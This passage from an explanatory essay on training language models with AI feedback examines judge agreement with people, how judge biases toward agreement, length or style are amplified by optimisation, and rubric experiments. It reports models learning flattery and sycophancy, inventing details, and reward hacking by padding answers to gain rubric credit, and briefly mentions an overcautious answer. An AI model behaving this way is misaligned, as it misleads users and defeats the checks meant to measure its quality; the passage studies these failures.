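Lee and colleagues also read the summaries. In some cases, the policy trained on human feedback had invented a plausible detail, such as the age of a post's author, where the one trained on AI feedback hadn't. A reader might approve of a summary without noticing this kind of error. The AI-feedback summaries were sometimes less fluent, with run-on sentences. But when raters ranked 70 pairs blind for accuracy, coverage and coherence, the difference between the two policies wasn't significant.

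On the Stanford Human Preferences data, a set of questions and answers from Reddit, neither policy improved meaningfully on the starting model once the researchers corrected for length. The evidence that AI feedback works as well as human feedback is therefore strong for summaries and for one set of assistant conversations, but weaker for everyday advice in general.

### Later work on trained models

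According to *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training*, researchers developed a hybrid of human and AI feedback in 2024 after finding that basic RLAIF made models more harmless but sometimes less correct. The loss of correctness is a serious problem for the view that the three targets stay together, because a user may well approve of a wrong answer that reads smoothly.

The strongest recent support comes from *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), which trained a model to write research plans, a harder task than most people give a chatbot. A frozen copy of the starting model graded each plan against a rubric that another model had extracted from a published paper. No person scored any plan during training. Afterwards, 25 machine-learning experts compared plans from before and after training for 100 research goals, with three experts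 judging each goal. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time.

Unusually, the experts also answered questions that come close to separating the three targets. The trained model won 77% of comparisons on meeting the requirements in the goal, which roughly measures instruction. It won 73% on which plan would lead to better research outcomes, which is the nearest measure of benefit, although the experts were predicting outcomes and nobody carried out the plans. So instruction, overall approval and expected benefit all improved. But the trained model's plans had become more complicated as well as more thorough, and it won only 36% of comparisons on feasibility and 44% on clarity of execution.

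The comparison was with the untrained model, so it doesn't show that AI feedback works as well as expert feedback would have. The result does fit the idea that noisy judges can still provide a useful signal. When Goel and colleagues had a jury of three stronger models grade the same plans, its agreement with the experts' consensus was only 0.297 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance in the same way as the scale above.

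### Agreement with people

Many studies measure how often a judge's verdict matches a person's, without doing any training. That number means little unless we also know how often two people agree, so the better studies report both. *GDPval* (2025) had experts compare pieces of professional work from their own occupations, which took over an hour per comparison, and tested an automated grader on the same task. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, checked GPT-5-nano against people on answers to engineering and cooking questions from Reddit. In *MKA* (2026), an automated grader and human experts marked explicit pass-or-fail criteria for professional tasks. Huang and colleagues ran two checks of Claude Opus 4.6 on their code of rules for chatbots, and the second was large enough to look at each rule separately.

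| Study and task | Judge and human agree | Two humans agree |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues: summaries | 78% | 73–77% |
| Karouzos and colleagues: Reddit questions | 62–80% | 69–77% |
| *GDPval*: professional work | 66% | 71% |
| *MKA*: pass-or-fail criteria | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| Huang and colleagues: all rules, first check | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| Huang and colleagues: all rules, second check | 82.2% | 86.7% |
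| Huang and colleagues: rule against flattery | 70% | 90% |

Most of these judges come within about five points of the human figure. One appears to beat it, but that judge had an advantage because Lee and colleagues tested it only on pairs where the human rater had been highly confident, while the 73–77% is an estimate for the whole dataset.

Matching the human figure is also a weaker result than it seems, because a judge that never made a mistake would agree with the experts more often than they agree with each other. If one answer in each *GDPval* pair is better and mistakes are independent, as in the earlier example, experts who agree 71% of the time are each right about 82% of the time, and a grader that agrees with them 66% of the time is right about 75% of the time. The five-point gap in agreement therefore corresponds to nearly eight points in accuracy.

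Similar overall agreement can also hide differences in judgment. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) looked at whether chatbots stick to a claim when a user disputes it. The judge's kappa with a human coder was 0.52, close to the 0.54 between two human coders. Yet when both people chose the same outcome from four options, the judge chose it only 44.9% of the time. After the researchers merged the four outcomes into keeping or dropping the claim, the judge matched the two people 85.2% of the time. It could apply the broad distinction but apparently drew the finer ones differently from both of them.

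Defenders of AI judges often attribute a judge's imperfect agreement with people to disagreement among the people themselves, and sometimes they are right. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark graded with rubrics, GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 against physicians on F1, where 1 is perfect agreement. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) argues that disagreement among physicians limits how high this score can go, since they disagree on about 22.5% of cases and their F1 with one another ranges from 0.57 to 0.73 across themes. But on a subset of HealthBench cases in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), graders reached only 0.667 to 0.674 against physicians who agreed with one another at 0.728, so disagreement among the physicians can't account for the whole gap.

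Human raters sometimes agree closely. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators rated 300 answers, and their scores correlated at 0.967 on average. If an AI judge's scores differ greatly from those of raters like these, human inconsistency is unlikely to be the main reason.

AI judges can also be more generous than people. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) found that automated and human grades fell within ten points of each other 40% of the time, compared with 46.7% for two human graders, and that the automated judge was 6.4 points more lenient on average. This leniency does no harm in GRPO if it is the same for every answer to a prompt, but we can't tell from the average whether it was.

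The flattery figure is much harder to explain by human error. Under the same assumptions as before, people who agree with each other 90% of the time are each right about 95% of the time, while a judge that agrees with them 70% of the time, as Claude did, is right about 72% of the time. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people slightly less often, at 65%. With only 20 answers for each rule, the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Still, all three judges agreed with people much less often than people agreed with each other, and flattery bears directly on whether the café owner hears about the rent.

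### From approval to benefit

Lee and colleagues' raters ranked answers by how good they seemed when read. When the raters liked the two policies equally, the result was good evidence that AI feedback had preserved approval. It was evidence about benefit only for requests where the answer people approve of is also the one that helps them.

Defenders can point out that for most requests, raters can check the result themselves. Someone who compares two shortened cover letters with the original can see which one kept the achievements, so their approval is a reasonable guide to benefit. The same is true of a summary when the rater has read the source. For these requests, equal ratings suggest that AI feedback serves users about as well as human feedback. The argument is weaker for factual questions, as the reports of lost correctness suggest.

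Equal ratings can't rule out a problem on the remaining requests. Suppose one request in ten resembles the café owner's, and two policies are equally good on the other nine. On the tenth, one policy always praises the plan and the other always names the rent problem. If raters pick the praise 84% of the time, as in the earlier example, the flattering policy wins 53.4% of all comparisons. A study would need more than 800 comparisons to distinguish that result clearly from 50%, and even then the result would count as a small win for the flattering policy.

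Defenders have evidence from one kind of conflict between the targets, which arises when a user asks for something dangerous and following the instruction could cause harm. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the policy trained on AI feedback gave harmless replies more often than the one trained on human feedback. The raters were asked specifically about harm, so the result doesn't rely on their general approval as a proxy for harmlessness. This makes it more plausible that a judge could also put a user's interests above the user's immediate approval if its principles required it.

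The code that Huang and colleagues wrote is a fairly direct test of that, because judges have to apply rules about user welfare that a user might not agree with in the moment. Claude Opus 4.6 did well on concrete rules. It agreed with people 97.5% of the time on whether a chatbot had invented a personal life for itself, slightly more often than people agreed with one another. On whether a chatbot had deferred to a user's mistaken or questionable claims, it agreed with people 70% of the time, while people agreed with one another 80% of the time. Together with the result on flattery, this suggests that a judge told to weigh the user's interests will do so better when the principle names something visible in the answer than when the judge has to decide how much praise or agreement the user's message deserved.

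## The case that AI judges add errors of their own

Critics of AI judges accept that scattered mistakes mostly cancel out, but think too many of a judge's mistakes are in the same direction. Among forty contractors, some habits offset one another. A single judge's habits leave a consistent pattern in the labels, which the reward model learns as if it were part of quality.

### How a small bias grows

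Suppose the judge's reward for an answer is

$$r = q + b f$$

where $q$ is the answer's quality and $f$ is 1 if the answer has some feature, such as agreeing with the user, and 0 if it doesn't. The number $b$ is the unearned bonus that the judge gives to the feature.

As before, the ideal policy under a drift penalty of strength $\beta$ multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. If all the answers are equally good, they all get the same factor $e^{q/\beta}$, and rescaling removes it. Answers with the feature also get a factor of $e^{b/\beta}$, so

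$$\text{new odds of the feature} = \text{old odds} \times e^{b/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model agrees with the user in 40% of its answers, or odds of 0.67. If $b/\beta$ is 0.5, the odds rise to 1.10 and the policy agrees about 52% of the time. If $b/\beta$ is 2, the odds rise to 4.93 and it agrees about 83% of the time.

The judge doesn't have to be very biased to produce this result. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a bonus of 0.5 means that the judge picks the agreeing answer 62% of the time when two answers are equally good. Training on this judge's labels gives the 52% figure when $\beta = 1$, and the same labels give 83% when $\beta = 0.25$.

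Answers often differ in quality. If the answer that corrects the user is better by $d$, the factor becomes $e^{(b-d)/\beta}$, so the bias increases agreement only when $b$ is larger than $d$. With $b = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.25$, agreement still rises from 40% to 60% when the quality gap is 0.3, but falls to 17% when the gap is 0.8. The bias is therefore less of a concern for everyday requests, where a clear translation is much better than a garbled one, but it can still raise agreement when a capable policy's answers are about equally good.

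### Why random mistakes are different

Now suppose the labeller has no bias but flips each label by accident with probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the answers look like. If $P$ is the probability of preferring A without these accidents, the labels show A preferred with probability

$$P' = \varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon) P$$

If a fifth of the labels flip at random, two equally good answers are still each preferred 50% of the time. The reward model learns no gap between them, and the policy still agrees with the user 40% of the time. When one answer is better, the flips shrink the gap that the reward model learns. With a true gap of 2, the better answer is preferred 88% of the time without flips and 73% with them, so the reward model learns a gap of about 1.

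Developers can largely make up for this by collecting more labels and halving $\beta$, which gives a gap of 1 the effect that a gap of 2 had before. Doing the same with a biased judge makes things worse, because more labels only let the reward model estimate $b$ more precisely, and a smaller $\beta$ magnifies its effect.

Experiments are mostly consistent with this account of random noise. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models with different shares of the labels randomised and tested them on clean comparisons. On one benchmark, accuracy was 80% with a quarter of the labels randomised, 76% with half and 53% with all of them.

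In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error in reinforcement learning. They trained small models on arithmetic problems and deliberately introduced errors into the program that checked the answers. Random errors mostly slowed learning and had little effect on the models' final performance. When the program accepted any answer that contained a particular word, the models learned to produce that word and ended up worse at arithmetic. Arithmetic problems have right answers, which preference judgments often lack, so the experiment tests how such errors affect training but not AI judges as developers use them.

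Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and concluded that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. They also found that random errors can greatly reduce performance. In one study, a model trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions scored 72% on a mathematics test, against 76% with correct rewards, but another model collapsed when only 30% were reversed. However, random errors don't push the policy towards a particular habit, such as flattery.

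### Which biases a policy can act on

The derivation also helps sort the known biases of AI judges. A bias changes the policy's behaviour if the policy can produce more of what the judge favours.

| Judge's error | Can the policy act on it? | Expected effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | No | Weaker preference for better answers |
| Favours the answer it reads first | No, if the order is random | Weaker preference for better answers |
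| Scores every answer to a prompt too high | No | None |
| Favours longer answers | Yes | Longer answers |
| Favours agreement with the user | Yes | More agreement |
| Favours its own style | Yes | Answers written more like the judge's |

The policy writes each answer before anyone decides its position in the judge's prompt. If the order is random, a position effect therefore cancels out between equally good answers, as it does when developers average both orders. Between unequal answers, it acts much like random noise. Suppose the judge adds 1 to the score of whichever answer comes first, and A deserves to score 1 higher than B. A's preference probability is then 88% when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. The average is 69%, so the reward model learns a gap of 0.8 instead of 1.

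Developers still need to randomise the order, because asking the judge to ignore it isn't enough. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine language models a prompt that warned against position bias, and all nine still favoured the answer labelled A. The order must also be unrelated to the content. If a developer always put the newer model's answer first, the reward model would learn to favour whatever distinguishes that model's writing.

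Length is different because the policy chooses it. If the judge adds 0.1 for every extra 100 words and $\beta$ is 0.25, training multiplies the odds of an answer that is 300 words longer and no better, relative to the shorter one, by 3.3. A word limit in the request, as with the cover letter, would help only if the judge's penalty for exceeding it were larger than the bonus for length.

The policy can also control whether it agrees with the user, although it has to infer the user's view from the prompt. A judge biased towards agreement favours the café owner's optimism in one conversation and another owner's pessimism in the next, so balancing the training data between optimists and pessimists doesn't remove the bias.

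Self-preference can lead a judge to favour its own answer over another model's. In RLAIF, both answers usually come from the policy, so a bonus for authorship would go to both and cancel out. But some of the policy's answers will resemble the judge's own writing more than others, perhaps in their headings, stock phrases or tone. If the judge favours that resemblance, the policy can learn to produce more of it.

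The closest available test is *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025), which studied models that generate their own rewards and varied how far errors in those rewards depended on the policy. At the same overall noise level, errors tied to the policy did substantially more harm than independent errors. Rewarding bad answers also did more harm than failing to reward good ones. These results fit the argument that a judge too similar to the policy is risky, but they don't establish that stylistic self-preference is the cause, because the test didn't isolate style.

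Some errors are tied to a topic rather than a writing style. For example, a judge might apply an outdated tax rule. The policy may learn the wrong answer to questions about that rule, but it can't spread the error to other requests because it doesn't control what users ask. Gupta and Joshi found that errors of this kind either reduced accuracy gradually or stayed limited.

How common a feature is at the start also matters. With $b/\beta = 2$, a feature in 40% of answers rises to 83%, while one in 1% of answers rises only to about 7%, and training can't reinforce one that never appears. Length and agreement are worrying partly because ordinary models already vary so much in both, so the policy already produces the higher-reward versions and doesn't have to discover them.

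### When optimisation raises agreement

So far, every agreeing answer has had the same bonus. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, allow the scores to vary. They consider prompts in which the user reveals a false belief, and they divide the possible answers into those that endorse it and those that don't. Let $p$ be the share of the starting model's answers that agree, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average values of $e^{r/\beta}$ among agreeing and correcting answers. For the ideal policy, their result is

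$$\text{change in agreement} = \frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Everything here is positive except possibly $m_1 - m_0$, so training raises agreement exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. In the earlier example, $p = 0.4$, $m_1 = 7.39$ and $m_0 = 1$, so agreement rises by 43 percentage points, from 40% to 83%. If a model almost always corrects the user, $p(1-p)$ is close to zero and training has little agreement to amplify.

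When optimisation is weak (large $\beta$), agreement rises if agreeing answers have the higher average score. Under strong optimisation, the result depends much more on the highest scores, and the direction can reverse. Shapira and colleagues construct a case of this kind. In a version with invented numbers, every agreeing answer scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth, an excellent one, scores 3. Agreeing answers have the higher average, 1 against 0.3, and with $\beta = 2$ agreement rises from 40% to 45%. With $\beta = 0.5$ it falls to 11%, because the policy now strongly favours the excellent corrections.

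The reverse can also happen if a few flattering answers score extremely well. Developers who compare only average scores may therefore predict the wrong direction. A similar theorem covers best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes $N$ answers and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. As $N$ grows, the outcome depends more on which kind of answer is more common at the very top of the ranking.

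Optimisation can amplify a preference for agreement, but that preference has to come from the reward. To trace it to the labels, Shapira and colleagues take all the pairs that contain one agreeing and one correcting answer, and average the log-odds that a labeller prefers the agreeing one. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the labellers' preferences, this average equals the mean score of the agreeing answers minus that of the correcting answers, so agreeing answers score higher on average exactly when it is positive. If the formula fits only approximately, a positive average still implies that agreeing answers have the higher mean score, provided it is large enough compared with the error in the fit.

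Agreeing answers can get a lower mean score than corrections even when labellers usually prefer them, because a few strong rejections can outweigh many mild preferences. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each beat a correction 70% of the time, while the tenth is so absurd that it wins once in 10,000 comparisons. Agreement wins 63% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are −0.16, so agreeing answers have the lower mean score.

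This mathematics applies whether the labeller is a person or a language model. It also suggests a remedy, which is to subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising is $\beta \ln(m_1/m_0)$ whenever that number is positive. In the simple case above, it equals $b$, which exactly cancels the unearned bonus. However, developers would need a reliable way to detect such agreement. If they use another language model to detect it, the policy may learn to exploit that model's errors too.

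Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on factual questions with known answers. Some prompts included a user's mistaken guess. In others, the user challenged the model's first answer by asking whether it was sure. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers under instructions to agree and 64 under instructions to correct, and public reward models scored them all. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average.

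They then applied best-of-N sampling to a different model. Larger values of $N$ made agreeing answers more common on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less common on the others. This is good evidence that differences in reward predict which way behaviour will change. The measured preference for agreement is less certain, because the two sets of instructions may also have produced answers that differed in tone or length, which the researchers did not control for. Corrections also had the higher average score on most prompts, so these reward models discouraged agreement more often than they encouraged it.

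This result complicates the case against AI judges, because all the reward models tested had learned from human comparisons. Shapira and colleagues attribute sycophancy to human preferences and say their analysis supports using feedback from explicit rules or other models. If people were the source of the bias, replacing them might reduce it. But many AI judges were themselves trained with RLHF, including the one in Constitutional AI that reasoned before answering, so they could have learned the same preference from people before labelling anything.

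### Human raters share biases too

The main objection to the argument from noise and bias is that human mistakes cancel only if they are unrelated, and often they aren't. For instance, InstructGPT's overcautious answer about the cannonball may have come from guidelines that all its labellers shared. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) searched Anthropic's human comparisons for labels that seemed to reward length or sycophancy, and concluded that biased labels were not uncommon.

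Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest another shared cause. Raters who work under stress might come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. The paper has no measurements of this hypothesized effect, but it gives an example of its possible size. If a fifth of labels come from stressed raters, and stress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, the overall preference for that answer moves from 50% to 53%. That corresponds to a $b$ of only 0.12, but with $\beta = 0.1$ it would raise a feature's frequency from 40% of answers to 69%.

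Hiring more raters under the same conditions wouldn't remove the three points, even if every rater worked independently. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) warns more generally that systematic bias in labels can carry over into the model, although many developers assume that collecting and combining more labels will improve quality.

What counts as an error also depends on the standard used. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that some disagreement between raters reflects real differences in values, so averaging it away loses information about what people want. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any gap between an AI judge's preference probabilities and people's. By that definition, a judge that prefers to tell the café owner about the rent is badly biased if most raters prefer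 the praise, but if quality means benefit, the raters are biased instead. In the earlier illustration, raters chose the praise 84% of the time, so its score is about 1.7 higher than that of the more useful answer.

Critics can accept all this and reply that a group of raters still varies more than one judge does. Kohli's study provides some evidence. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other, for instance whether one contradicts the other, on items that 100 people had already labelled. Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the human majority, and measured how often the models were wrong on the same items. If the average correlation between the errors of $n$ judges is $\rho$, the number of independent votes they are worth is

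$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

On the main dataset $\rho$ was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Across three datasets, ten human labels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes.

Asking judges to reason in writing made their errors slightly more alike, and rewording the prompt changed almost nothing. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar result for 21 combinations of models and prompts used to check product data. Together, the 21 were worth about 2.6 independent votes, and adding a new prompt contributed much less than adding a model from a different family. Consulting several AI judges therefore recovers only part of the variety that a group of people provides. Averaging several reward models, which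 Liu, Shi and Sun describe as a way to reduce the effect of any one model's errors, can't remove a bias that all of them learned from the same judge.

However, Kohli's comparison with people treated the human majority as correct, so a bias that most people share doesn't count as an error. Kohli also estimated the human figure by drawing labels from the pooled answers as though the annotators were interchangeable, which could hide an individual annotator's consistent habits. The study is good evidence that AI judges tend to make the same mistakes as one another, but it can't establish that people share less bias.

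Variety also helps only with the part of a bias that differs between raters. Suppose raters' bonuses for agreement average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average across 40 independent raters will almost always fall between 0.04 and 0.36, but a single judge from the same distribution could easily have a bonus of 0.7. With $\beta = 0.25$, a bonus of 0.2 raises agreement from 40% to 60%, and one of 0.7 raises it to 92%. On these assumptions, the 40 raters would still teach the policy to agree too much, but relying on one judge would risk far more excessive agreement.

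A judge with a bonus of −0.3 is equally likely in this example and would reduce agreement to 17%. But developers can test several judges before training and choose between them. They can also combine people and models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared ways of labelling preferences and found strong biases in different language models, but models working under human guidance matched a trusted set of labels better than either people or models did alone.

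## The case that the wording of the principles decides

A third view puts most of the responsibility on the wording of the principles or rubric, because a competent judge mostly passes on what that text rewards. A developer who tests several judges and picks the least biased one can still train a sycophantic model if the judge's instructions call for sycophancy. On this view, if the text puts approval ahead of benefit, the policy learns to do the same, even when the judge interprets every line correctly. The cover-letter rubric, which penalized excess length more than a made-up award, is a small example.

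In the notation used earlier for a judge's bias, the view splits the unearned bonus $b$ for a feature such as agreement into two parts:

$$b = b_{\text{text}} + b_{\text{judge}}$$

Any judge that follows the text gives the bonus $b_{\text{text}}$, while $b_{\text{judge}}$ is whatever a particular judge adds or subtracts. Averaging judges from different companies can shrink $b_{\text{judge}}$, but it doesn't change $b_{\text{text}}$ because all of them are given the same text.

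If this is right, changing only the wording of the principles should change what the policy learns, and replacing a weak judge with a strong one should leave some of the damage. Researchers have tested both predictions.

### Rubrics for pleasant-sounding values

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) asked in *From Preference Data to Personalization* whether a rubric for a harmless-sounding value, such as courtesy or empathy, could teach a model to agree with users who are wrong. They changed only the rubric's text.

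The researchers started with 3,602 values from a catalogue based on 308,210 real conversations between people and AI, and looked for those most likely to cause sycophancy. Claude 4 Sonnet rated how likely each value was to make a model sycophantic if a judge gave it too much weight. For the 200 most promising candidates, it then looked at 20 scenarios, each with a sycophantic answer and a more appropriate one, and predicted which answer a judge devoted to that value would prefer. From the 50 values most closely tied to the sycophantic answers, the researchers chose 20 that differed from one another, including supportiveness, mentorship and social harmony. Because the values were selected this way, the experiment is good at detecting an effect but can't show how common the effect is.

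Claude Opus wrote a rubric for each value, from a prompt that didn't mention sycophancy. The rubrics were short paragraphs rather than weighted lists. Under the supportiveness rubric, the judge had to reward answers that "validate their views" and penalise those that "challenge the user's position". The social harmony rubric defined the best answers as those that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Each value also had a second rubric that suppressed it by rewarding the opposite, which for social harmony was "factual corrections even when they create social friction".

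Everything else stayed the same. The policy was Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, which wrote eight answers to each prompt. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored each answer from 1 to 5 under the rubric, and GRPO used the scores to update the policy. Each run lasted 1,000 steps and used about 16,000 prompts.

The researchers tested the trained models on about 3,300 messages written to invite agreement, each containing a claim already labelled as sound or unsound. A separate grader, which never saw the training rubrics, counted answers that failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting (inappropriate agreement). The grader matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 examples.

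| Judge's rubric during training | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Value emphasised | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Value suppressed | 36.93% |

For all 20 values, emphasising the value produced more inappropriate agreement than suppressing it. If each comparison were a coin toss, that would happen about once in a million tries. The gap was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 percentage points, and was 3.97 for social harmony. The average gap grew from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.07 after 250, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000.

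These effects are small considering how bluntly some of the rubrics discourage correction. The 2.95-point gap combines two shifts from the neutral judge's results: emphasising a value raised inappropriate agreement by about 2 points, and suppressing it lowered the rate by about 1. The gap was still growing when training stopped, so longer runs might have widened it. The evidence for any single value is weak. On a finer scale of agreeableness, the uncertainty ranges of 38 of the 40 runs overlapped with that of the neutral run, so the result depends on the consistent pattern across pairs.

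Bhattacharjee and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 20 values drawn at random from the catalogue, and this time the effects went in both directions. Emphasising self-expression led to more inappropriate agreement than suppressing it, whereas emphasising realistic expectations or clinical precision led to less. This is unsurprising given the rubrics' wording. The self-expression rubric favours answers that make the user feel "understood and validated", while the one for realistic expectations penalises answers that leave a user's clearly unrealistic assumptions uncorrected.

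The random values are probably the better evidence for the third view, because the same judge and training method pushed the policy in either direction depending on the text of the values. A judge that ignored its rubric and favored agreement could not have produced both results. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn against using their figures to estimate how common or large accidental sycophancy is in deployed RLAIF systems. They trained one small model with one algorithm, and they picked the main set of values because it was likely to cause the problem.

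### Separating judge errors from gaps in the rubric

Training against a rubric can fail in two ways. The judge can give credit for a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric can leave out something important, so that even a judge that applies it correctly rewards a worse answer. Either can lead to *reward hacking*, in which the policy raises its training score while moving away from what the score was meant to measure. Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, designed their study to distinguish between these failures.

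The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical questions and separately on science questions. In each field they ran the training once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) served as reference judges. They graded the same answers against the same rubrics but had no influence on training. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the majority of the reference judges on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed with that majority on 92% of criteria in both fields.

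To measure judge error, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the policy's answers every 25 steps. They then calculated the exploitation rate, which is the share, by weight, of newly credited criteria that all three reference judges rejected. If the policy gains credit for ten equally weighted criteria and all three judges reject four of them, the rate is 40%.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
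|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rises from 39% to 65% | Rises from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Late in training, most of the new credit the weak judge gave was for things the answers hadn't done. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise in the medical setting. Scores on HealthBench, the medical benchmark, also suffered. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277, while the one trained with the strong judge finished at 0.316.

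Both judges made similar kinds of mistakes, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They accepted answers that met only one part of a two-part criterion, treated implied points as stated, or gave credit for being roughly on topic.

So far the results favour critics who blame the judge, since a better judge removed most of the exploitation. The second half of the study asks whether the answers had become better overall. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with the strong judge and had the reference judges compare its answers with those of the starting model. When the reference judges used the rubrics, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged without the rubrics, they preferred the starting model on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, show where the trained model lost ground:

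| Quality | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The "rubric-free" judges also had written criteria. Their prompt defined five of these qualities and told them to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The comparison is therefore between two sets of criteria applied by the same three models. This makes it stronger evidence that wording can reverse a verdict, but weaker evidence that the trained model was worse, because the "rubric-free" prompt explicitly asks for the accuracy and brevity that the trained model had lost. No doctor compared the answers, but a patient would probably mind the drop in factual correctness, whatever they thought about length.

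Judge quality mattered here too. On the medical questions, the overall rating fell by 2.26 after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 after training with the strong one. On the science questions, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively. The stronger judge therefore prevented more than half of the decline in both fields. Proponents of the third view still have to explain the remaining decline.

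### How a rubric comes to reward coverage

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for the explanation in the rubrics' criteria. They classified 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts, about 26 per prompt. Things an answer should include, such as facts, lists of symptoms, disclaimers and formatting, accounted for 90.2% of the weight. Things it should avoid, including factual errors, accounted for 8.6%, and the rest fit neither group. This imbalance is easy to create by accident, because anyone writing a rubric can list what a good answer should mention but can't foresee every way an answer might mislead.

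On a 100-point scale, the "include" criteria carry 90.2 points and the "avoid" criteria carry 8.6. An answer that goes from meeting every "avoid" criterion to meeting none therefore loses 8.6 points, which it can recover by raising the share of "include" criteria it meets by 9.5 percentage points. In the medical run with the strong judge, the share of "include" criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, which added 13.4 points. The share of "avoid" criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%, which subtracted only 0.2.

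The same incentive applies to each additional paragraph. Suppose all criteria have a weight of 1 and one of them requires the answer to contain no false statements. A new paragraph has a 30% chance of meeting one more "include" criterion and a 20% chance of introducing the answer's first error. Its expected value is

$$0.3 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 1 = +0.1$$

so it pays to add the paragraph. Once the answer contains an error, it has already failed the criterion about false statements, and further errors cost nothing. The next paragraph is then worth the full 0.3. Its length costs nothing either, unless a criterion asks for brevity. GRPO will therefore tend to favour longer answers.

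The medical model behaved as this predicts. Its average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and its answers contained more claims, including more incorrect ones. For the same prompt, answers tended to be longer when they met more "include" criteria, but there was no such relationship for "avoid" criteria.

Mahmoud and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational. They didn't train another model on rebalanced rubrics, which would be the obvious test, and they ran each setup only once. HealthBench offers a partial check, since physicians wrote its rubrics and gave 22.5% of the weight to things to avoid. On its questions, the trained model's overall rating was 0.24 lower than the starting model's, compared with 1.02 lower on the original questions. Excluding ties, judges with and without the rubrics agreed on 58.5% of prompts, compared with 27.8% on the original questions. A more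 balanced rubric would produce both results, but the questions were also different, and the model never trained on the HealthBench rubrics.

The café owner could easily get this kind of answer. If a rubric gave one point each for discussing the menu, location, staffing, marketing and rent, an answer that covered all five would get full marks even if it never mentioned that the rent makes the plan unworkable. The judge would have applied the rubric correctly, and the owner might even be impressed by how thorough the answer was.

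### Combining the same criteria differently

Adding criteria about what to avoid is one remedy, but *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that part of the problem is how the criteria combine into a reward. Its main experiment trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics, using the usual weighted sum of criteria as the reward. On HealthBench, the model's score on detailed criteria for each question, similar to those used in training, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria, which test whether the answer gets the decision right for the user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in the text.

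The researchers could detect the incentive before training by editing the model's answers and scoring them again. Naming an additional item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9.

They then kept the wording of every criterion the same and changed how the criteria counted. They put related criteria into groups and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, instead of adding up all the points. In a group of three equally weighted criteria, meeting one always earns a third of the group's weight under a weighted sum. With grouping, it earns the whole weight if the answer also meets the other two, and nothing otherwise. If the policy meets each of the other two 20% of the time, independently, it meets both 4% of the time. If it meets each 90% of the time, it meets both 81% of the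 time. Meeting an easy criterion therefore adds very little to the expected score when the policy usually fails the others in the group.

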